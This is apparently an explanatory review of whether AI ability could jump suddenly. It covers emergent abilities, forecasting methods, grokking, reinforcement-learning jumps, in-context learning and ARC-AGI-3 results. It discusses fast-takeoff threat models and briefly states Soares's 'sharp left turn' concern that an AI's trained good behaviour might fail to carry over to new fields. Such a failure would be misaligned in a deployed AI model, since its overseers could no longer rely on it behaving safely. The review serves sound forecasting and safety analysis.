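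A real jump is less dangerous if developers can predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a way to do this for some tasks. When they fine-tuned a small model on examples of a task, it began to beat random guessing earlier in training than it would have with only a prompt, and more examples moved that point earlier still. They measured how the point shifted as they reduced the number of examples, and could then extrapolate to when a model would succeed with almost none.

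They tried this on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using only versions with 3 billion weights to predict when larger ones would improve. How far ahead they could predict depended on the task. For MMLU, they could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but only 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

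Those multiples amount to little calendar time. If effective training compute grows sixteenfold a year, a fourfold lead lasts six months and a 1.9-fold lead less than three. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's thousandfold lead in predicting abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree. They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, and estimated that the Llama 2 family would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights. Nobody could check the estimate, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

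Continuous metrics can give earlier warning of new abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a testbed of 25 training datasets in which such metrics made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the target compute. This works only if the small models' probabilities contain some information about the task, and they may contain none below a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found.

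Another approach is to look for warning signs inside a model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments in which a sign appeared about 84% of the way to the ability's emergence. If that ratio held in a frontier model, the sign for an ability that emerged on day 60 of training would appear on about day 51. But researchers need to know what sign to look for, and they don't know it for most of the abilities that worry them. To measure the false-alarm rate, they also need training runs in which the ability never appears, and frontier companies have no such runs.

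All these methods require a task that somebody has already thought of. Snell and colleagues' method also needs examples to fine-tune on, and they warn that fine-tuning may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, as dangerous general abilities probably do.

### When the task itself is all-or-nothing

A jump that comes from the metric can still be dangerous. Snell and colleagues point out that the measure people care about is often discontinuous itself. For example, a break-in that requires a hundred steps fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and there is no chance to recover from errors, the whole attempt succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. Someone watching only for successful break-ins would see a sudden new danger, even though the AI had improved steadily.

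Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two features of emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. The rise in this example is sharp, but anyone who measured the success rate of individual steps could predict it. The metric argument is therefore a reason for developers to measure those steps, but the consequences could still arrive suddenly.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish a long task even if its individual steps are unreliable, and learning to correct mistakes could make success rise faster than the formula implies. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. An attack that works 1% of the time looks like a failure on a benchmark, but an attacker who can try it 100 times without getting caught has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

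Software security may offer an example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to fix them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The increase shows how quickly practical effects can follow once a model is good enough to use, but it doesn't measure how far the ability itself had jumped, because it reflects an organised search as well as a better model.

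### Has general ability jumped?

A takeoff scenario needs a jump in general ability, not just in one skill. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed differ by a factor of nearly 30,000 in training compute. If a model acquires thousands of skills abruptly but at different scales, its overall ability can still rise smoothly. A general jump would require many skills to emerge at the same scale, perhaps because they all depend on one missing component. The four datasets that share a loss threshold are weak evidence that this can happen, since they cover only exam questions and maths problems.

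The best available way to test for jumps is to look at broad measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score on it rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. In later data, the doubling time was about three and a half months. The website Globaia reports that the horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

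Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these changes were more than noise. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. They found strong evidence of acceleration on the capabilities index, the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best overall, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

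This is the closest thing to a general jump in the record, but it differs from the one in the scenario. It coincided with a change in method, as companies used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and let models spend more compute on each answer. It didn't come from simply making the same kind of model larger. It may also be less general than it looks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where companies can most easily train models by trial and reward because computers can check the answers automatically.

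There is some doubt about the cause because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the capabilities index. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already started to speed progress up. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes a steady rise of 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, but on each individual measure, several curves that keep getting steeper also made good predictions. The data up to April 2026 couldn't distinguish a steady, faster pace from a continuing acceleration, and the two have very different implications for a takeoff.

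### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview was the most striking single departure from trend in the spring of 2026. It scored 5.8 points above the trend line on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. That is large for a model that came only two months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but small compared with the jump a sudden takeoff would require.

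Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* weighed several explanations, including that the lead might be a fluke or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind its competitors. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, which includes models from other companies. A commenter on the post pointed out that these estimates only convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so they are not an independent test. They are still what one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up.

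The model may also have been unusually large. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests to Todd that it was about five times the size. If so, extra scale did produce a gain above the trend, as the scenario requires, but the gain was modest and depended on a big increase in spending. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months. Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly afterwards, was only one point above the old trend line.

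Third, the index may have favoured what Anthropic was working on. Todd's best guess is that it contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which an AI takes a long series of actions by itself, while Epoch AI's index depends more on advanced mathematics. A lead concentrated in agentic programming would be less general, but Todd thinks those skills matter more for starting a self-improvement loop.

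He doubted that AI assistance was the main cause. He estimated that the true labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.6, which he thought would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Making six months of progress in two months is a speedup by a factor of three. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this.

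Todd considered a fluke, catching up and a large training run the most plausible explanations, but results from one model were hardly enough to tell them apart. Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup change greatly when the starting point moves by a single model. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it began one model later. METR later found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes a pure fluke less likely.

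### The reply that the jump comes later

Many people who expect a fast takeoff don't see smooth progress so far as evidence against their view. They say they expected a sudden change only once AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself, so the debate was never about whether GPT-4 would be a leap over GPT-3. One defender of this position admits being mildly surprised by the smoothness, but says few people on either side made strong predictions about this period.

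The reply is largely sound, for the same reason that sixty years without an intelligence explosion prove little. Smooth progress doesn't support a fast takeoff either, because gradual takeoffs also begin that way. But someone who argued that scale alone would produce a sudden general ability can't use this reply, because each new generation of larger models tested that theory and none has produced a jump of the required size.

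The reply also relies on a different mechanism. If the sudden change depends on AI doing research, then the self-improvement loop has to make the takeoff fast, rather than emergent abilities. A critic in the same debate doubted that anything special would happen when AI went from automating 99.99% of a researcher's work to automating all of it. Automating the last 0.01% could matter more than its size if the rest of the work had been waiting for a human's decisions. But if AI takes over research gradually, progress should speed up gradually too, and companies would be able to measure the acceleration well before research was fully automated.

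## Grokking: sudden generalisation after long training

Grokking happens within a single training run, unlike emergent abilities, which researchers look for by comparing smaller models with larger ones. In a takeoff scenario, a company's new model might spend weeks imitating expert reasoning without being able to reason well itself, while its training loss barely changes. It might then learn to reason well shortly before training ends.

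*takes on takeoff*, a forum post about possible sources of discontinuity, describes a version of this idea in which, at some scale, there is "some kind of grokking without any change in techniques" and the network's internal structure changes so much that earlier trends break. The post's main concern is that safety methods that worked before the change would then fail. For this to happen, grokking would have to occur in frontier models, affect many abilities at once and give developers little warning.

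### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which has 9,312 possible equations. They trained the network on half of them and tested it on the other half. The network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. Each number was an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

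The network got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on the unseen equations got worse between step 100 and step 100,000, which would have given a developer watching it good reason to stop training.

In the published graph, the first 1,000 steps take up as much space as the last 999,000. For this reason, a commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, thought that grokking only looked sudden. The commenter estimated that the improvement began about 3% of the way through training. Even if it began at step 100,000, it took up most of the run. Generalisation therefore wasn't quick, although it came much later than memorisation.

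The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to combine reorderings of five objects. In that range, each percentage point of data removed made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer, so removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. With much more data, the scores on training and test equations rose more or less together. On a few tables, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

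### What changes inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a grokked network computed its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

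The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each input number a into an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It does the same for b.
2. It combines the two angles with a trigonometric identity: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.
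4. It repeats this for five values of k and adds up the scores.

The wrapping round happens automatically, because moving 113 places is always a whole number of turns. The network needs several values of k because one alone hardly separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998 instead of 1. If all five values counted equally, that answer would score about 1.4 out of 5.

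To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

They could then measure how much of the algorithm the network had learned at each point in training. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. Another, excluded loss, is its error on the training data when those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised the training data does not need them, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on the algorithm.

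| Epochs | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on other pairs | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | The network memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | 100% | Low | The trigonometric algorithm gradually forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | The network sheds its memorised answers |

The jump in accuracy therefore came after the algorithm had formed, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this kind of jump as "a delayed readout of a slow internal change".

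These measures would be hard to use as an alarm. The researchers had to study the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track, and they say they have no way to predict when a jump will come. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also reports that a measure that tracks progress well on modular addition is not the right one for multiplication. Even for addition, changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a frontier model would use to plan a research project, so nobody could build the equivalent measure for it.

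### Why generalisation comes late

One explanation relies on weight decay, a common training method that keeps pulling a network's weights towards zero. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two circuits, or parts of the network that each carry out a computation, one of which memorises while the other generalises. Training favours high scores for correct answers, but weight decay penalises large weights, so the network ends up relying on the circuit that produces high scores with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it has to store, whereas a generalising circuit needs no larger weights for 10,000 examples than for 2,000. Above some critical amount of data, the generalising circuit therefore needs smaller weights to produce the same scores, but the network memorises first because memorising is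 quicker to learn.

This account predicts that if a network that has grokked continues training on much less data, memorising should again become more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on unseen examples fell from perfect to almost zero. The amount of data at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had also predicted. They expected that some networks trained on close to this amount might generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did, including one that settled at 83% accuracy.

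The account is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division example. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) also reports grokking in networks whose weights grew during training. It attributes the delay to "lazy" training, in which a network fits its training data while barely changing its features, the quantities it computes from its input. The network generalises only later, when it learns features that suit the task.

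On this view, grokking requires a lazy start and initial features that are poorly suited to the task. It also requires enough data to make generalisation possible, but little enough that the network can fit it without generalising. Kumar and colleagues controlled the laziness with a single number that multiplies the network's output. As they lowered this number, the delay before generalisation shrank and grokking eventually disappeared, both in an image-recognition network and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

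Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks often fail to grok without weight decay because of rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing any of its answers. The scores therefore keep growing. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, once the correct answer's score leads the others by about 16, the computer rounds the other scores' contribution to the loss down to zero. The loss becomes exactly zero, and learning largely stops before the network has found the general rule.

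If this is right, more numerically stable arithmetic should allow grokking without weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues found that it did. When they also removed the part of each training update that only rescales the weights, the delay disappeared, and on one subtraction task the network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Representing the numbers as short binary codes instead of 113 separate symbols also removed the delay. The data became harder to memorise, and accuracy on training and test examples rose together.

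These explanations are partly compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weight decay can start or speed up the shift from lazy training to feature learning. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, criticises several existing explanations, including circuit efficiency, for being only qualitative.

Researchers can often create or remove the delay in grokking by changing the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it is most dramatic. *Position* (2025) goes further and describes grokking as a special case of poor network initialisation. This matters for takeoff scenarios because a company that tunes its training to learn as much as possible from each step will tend to avoid such delays, even if it never considers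 grokking.

### The evidence from language models

A language model usually sees most of its training text only about once, so researchers can't simply compare its scores on repeated and unseen examples. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) instead compared the number of passages a model had memorised with its benchmark scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialised knowledge. The study used ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low.

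Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text from the same field. Mathematics and programming required much more memorised text than the other two fields. The model memorised different groups of passages at different times rather than switching all at once from memorising to generalising, and the delay before it could answer related questions was longer for harder material. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, and say that global grokking "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

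Even the local jumps may be less sharp than they look. The researchers grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time. Any group chosen this way will show a rise around that time, however gradually the ability developed. Also, with ten saved copies, a sudden jump would look the same as a climb that lasts a tenth of the training run. The lag in the ungrouped benchmark scores is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on this sorting.

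The same experiment produced a more general progress measure than the one for modular addition, because developers could track it without knowing what algorithm the model was learning. OLMoE contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. After the loss had levelled off, related passages increasingly took similar routes through the experts. The similarity of the routes correlated strongly with benchmark scores in all four fields, while the training loss did not. So far, though, the result comes from at most ten points in one model's training, and two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not they are connected.

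*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar lag in how models with 35 million to 130 million weights learn five grammatical patterns. The models first reached high accuracy on test examples that their training text had in effect exposed them to, and only later on the others.

Longer training doesn't always lead to generalisation. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that trained on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It got about 98% of additions and subtractions of the familiar kind right, but its score on a held-out combination of numbers stayed at 0%. This was a single run, and the model might have generalised eventually, but the result shows that developers can't count on grokking to make a model generalise when it has only memorised.

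### Jumps in reinforcement learning

The most striking jumps come from reinforcement learning, which companies now rely on to train reasoning models. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) introduces a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players design factories that sort robots. These puzzles use a newly invented programming language, so models couldn't have seen solutions in their training data.

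The researchers began with a version of Qwen3 that has 4 billion weights and solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model earned a reward only for a complete solution and never found one. They therefore gave partial credit for a while, based on how many test cases each program passed. This raised the share of complete solutions slightly, but it stayed below 1%. After they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the share remained below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles.

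This resembles the scenario more closely than modular addition does, since a language model quickly learned something it could not do at all before. However, it isn't grokking in the strict sense, because the model was failing its training puzzles until the jump. Developers who watched the reward would have seen the change as it happened. All-or-nothing scoring may also explain some of the jump's sharpness, as it does for many emergent abilities.

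*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. While a task is far too hard, nearly all the model's rewards come from lucky guesses, from which it learns nothing useful. Once it can solve the task reliably enough to earn rewards for correct reasoning, it improves quickly. The theory predicts long plateaus when the next tasks are much harder than those the model has mastered.

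What the models learned was fairly narrow. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial-credit method failed and the model never found a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200. They then tested it on other kinds of problem:

| Test problems | Success rate after training |
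|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Harder still | 15–50% |
| Hardest | Below 10% |
| New combinations of skills from training | 60–70% |
| Problems that need a new kind of solution | Near zero |

The score on new combinations is impressive, because the model had solved almost none of them before training. The near-zero score on problems that need new kinds of solution matters more for a takeoff, because AI research often requires such solutions. A jump that doesn't carry over to these problems would speed up only some parts of the research.

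### Would many delayed transitions add up to a jump?

Classic grokking depends on training repeatedly on a small dataset. If Power and colleagues used their standard batch size for the division example, the network trained on each equation about 110,000 times. Grokking in this sense is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because a model that never trains on the same example twice can't do better on its training data than on new data.

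*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run out of high-quality text and look for gains from training longer on the same data. But a company that showed its model every document ten times would still fall far short of 110,000 repetitions. And if a frontier model took three months to memorise its data and a hundred times as long to generalise, generalisation would take 25 years at the same computing speed. Late jumps are more likely in reinforcement learning, which often reuses small sets of problems. In the Manufactoria experiment, the model went through its 742 training puzzles about 29 times during the 450-step plateau.

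Grokking is also sharpest on tasks with one good general solution and no intermediate solution between it and memorisation. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on this gap. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that a network learns at different speeds, since predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that even in modular addition, grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five.

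Even if a frontier model does learn its skills abruptly, its overall progress can still be smooth, as with emergent abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, argue that scaling laws arise in this way. In their theory, a model learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the usefulness of skills follows a power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives the resulting formula. If the frequency of the jth most common skill is proportional to j^(−α), then:

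loss remaining after n skills ∝ n^(−(α − 1))

With α = 2, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/n, so learning the 1,001st skill reduces it by only 0.1%. A model could therefore learn a skill suddenly and completely with little change in its average loss. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on artificial datasets, but their evidence from language models is tentative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that found breakthroughs, hidden in the average loss, on particular groups of examples.

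Average loss can change smoothly while an ability people care about changes suddenly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) notes that success rates multiply across the skills an ability needs. If a research project needs 30 skills and a model has 29 of them, learning the last one could turn constant failure into success while the loss barely changes.

A jump in general ability would again require many different tasks to depend on the same missing skill. This is conceivable, because language models acquire some widely useful components fairly abruptly, such as the induction heads that help them learn from a prompt. But OLMoE gained its abilities field by field, and the Manufactoria jump covered one family of puzzles. Like grokking, the jumps in reinforcement learning have been shown in small systems, while a late transition that makes a frontier model competent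 across many fields at once remains speculative. Developers could look for such a transition by regularly testing saved copies of a model on tasks outside its training data, including after the training loss has levelled off.

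## Learning new skills in context

Unlike grokking, in-context learning happens after training has ended. In the takeoff scenarios that rely on it, a deployed model learns an unfamiliar field in a day by reading and then works like a specialist. The usual comparison is with human history. Evolution changes brains very slowly, yet people with much the same brains went from stone tools to spacecraft by learning.

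### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would probably need no specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. His main worry is that the good behaviour its developers trained into it would not carry over to these new fields.

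Soares says that he isn't talking about self-improvement, since humans outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains. He doesn't tie the turn to one mechanism, but a model that could learn any subject from a prompt would fit his description. His evidence is that natural selection produced one species, humans, that suddenly beat all the others at flying fast, flying high and carrying cargo. He expected critics to answer that culture explains this, and chose not to argue the point.

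Quintin Pope made that reply by quantifying the earlier point that most of what an animal learns dies with it, while human culture saves some of what people learn. He assumed that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. On those figures, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution even if it saved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned. Pope argued that AI developers already avoid losing most of what is learned, because they put most of their compute into one large training run and keep what the model learns. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

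Critics replied that many animals learn from their parents but have not built civilisations. A defender of Pope can answer that humans pass on far more, since a person can explain how to fight a lion without going near one. But group size or competition to outwit other people could also have been the decisive cause. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy.

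Pope's argument also fits training better than deployment. A deployed model loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, much as the animals in his argument lose what they have learned when they die. A developer who fixed that loss might therefore set off a burst of progress, though probably a smaller one than humans had, because training already gives models a large share of what people have written down. Its size would depend on how much models really learn in context and how much of that they could keep.

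### How a model learns from its prompt

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if each word is one token and a model has read "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next, because that word followed "Mrs" before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied these heads in 34 transformers.

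1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for an earlier position that followed the word "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies that word forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "Dursley" as the next word.

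The procedure works for any pair of words, even in random sequences that appear nowhere in the training data. It can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models were worse at predicting "Potter" once induction heads had formed. The researchers suspect that looser versions of the circuit, which match similar words as well as identical ones, account for most of the in-context learning in large models.

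"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gap, which reflects how much the extra text helps, stayed below 0.15 nats until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. The probability the model gave the correct token was typically less than 16% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th before this change, and about 50% higher after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers only 1% to 2% of a large model's training.

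Experiments on small models suggest that induction heads caused the gain. One-layer models can't chain two heads together, and they never gained much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the models to let each position draw on the previous token, as the first head does, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper ones gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 points in training.

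*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses how long an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified transformer. The training time required grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the training time.

This sudden change is broader than the jumps in single skills, because it shows up in the average loss, where a jump in arithmetic would not be visible. But it happens near the start of training in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined, and they saw no second bump of this kind. Their measure of in-context learning then stayed about constant for the rest of training and was similar across model sizes. Today's frontier models presumably went through the change long before anyone deployed them, so a takeoff scenario would need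 another, much later one.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Learning a profession takes much more than continuing a pattern. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a transformer could learn something closer to a rule from its prompt. The paper used linear functions, which multiply each of 20 input numbers by a fixed weight and add up the results. Every training prompt contained example inputs and outputs from a new random function, and the model had to predict the output for the next input.

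The researchers then tested the model on functions that weren't in its training data. Twenty examples are enough to determine such a function exactly. With 20 examples, the model's error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorising can't explain this, because using the closest of the 32 million functions in the training data would have given an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although its closest match would have given an error of 0.5.

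The model therefore learned a function from the prompt, but it had already learned how to learn functions of that type over half a million training steps. Garg and colleagues got similar results with decision trees and small neural networks, again after training on each type. The model coped well with noisy examples and with inputs from a different range, so the method it had learned was fairly general within that class of functions. The experiment doesn't show that a model can use a prompt to learn a kind of task that training never prepared it for.

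It is harder to say what training prepared language models for. A prompt with three French words and their English translations may only indicate which existing skill to use, without teaching the model anything new. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples seemed to matter mostly for showing the topic and the format. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that a prompt might mark positive film reviews as negative. Small models largely ignored the change, but the largest ones followed the reversed labels even though these contradicted what they had learned in training, so large models, at least, do take new information from examples.

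A better test uses material that can't have been in the training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored each translation out of 100 by how closely its character sequences matched those of a correct version. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

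*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested the book's explanations and its example sentences separately. Almost all the improvement came from the examples, so the resemblance to the scenario's model, which learns a field by reading, is weaker than it looks. The models tested are now old, and current ones may make better use of explanations. But the result is a reason not to treat a good score after reading a textbook as proof that a model can apply what the textbook explains.

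### Games without instructions

The most demanding recent test of learning at run time is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Humans can solve all the games, but in March 2026 frontier AI systems scored below 1%.

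The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) explains that it compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, and penalises extra actions quadratically. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for the level. A system can therefore complete levels and still get a low score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

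Scores rose very quickly. The best verified result on the foundation's private games went from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, a foundation figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. All these results come from the foundation's standard test setup.

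ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern in which a frontier model that works out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in games they could solve. This pattern helps explain the steep rise, since a modest improvement in working out rules can turn a near-zero score on a game into a near-perfect one.

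### What the 100% score adds

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, but with an adapted setup. The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees at each step and what carries over to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every action, so the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

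ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write, and the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The difference was greatest when the model did little reasoning at each step:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
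| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

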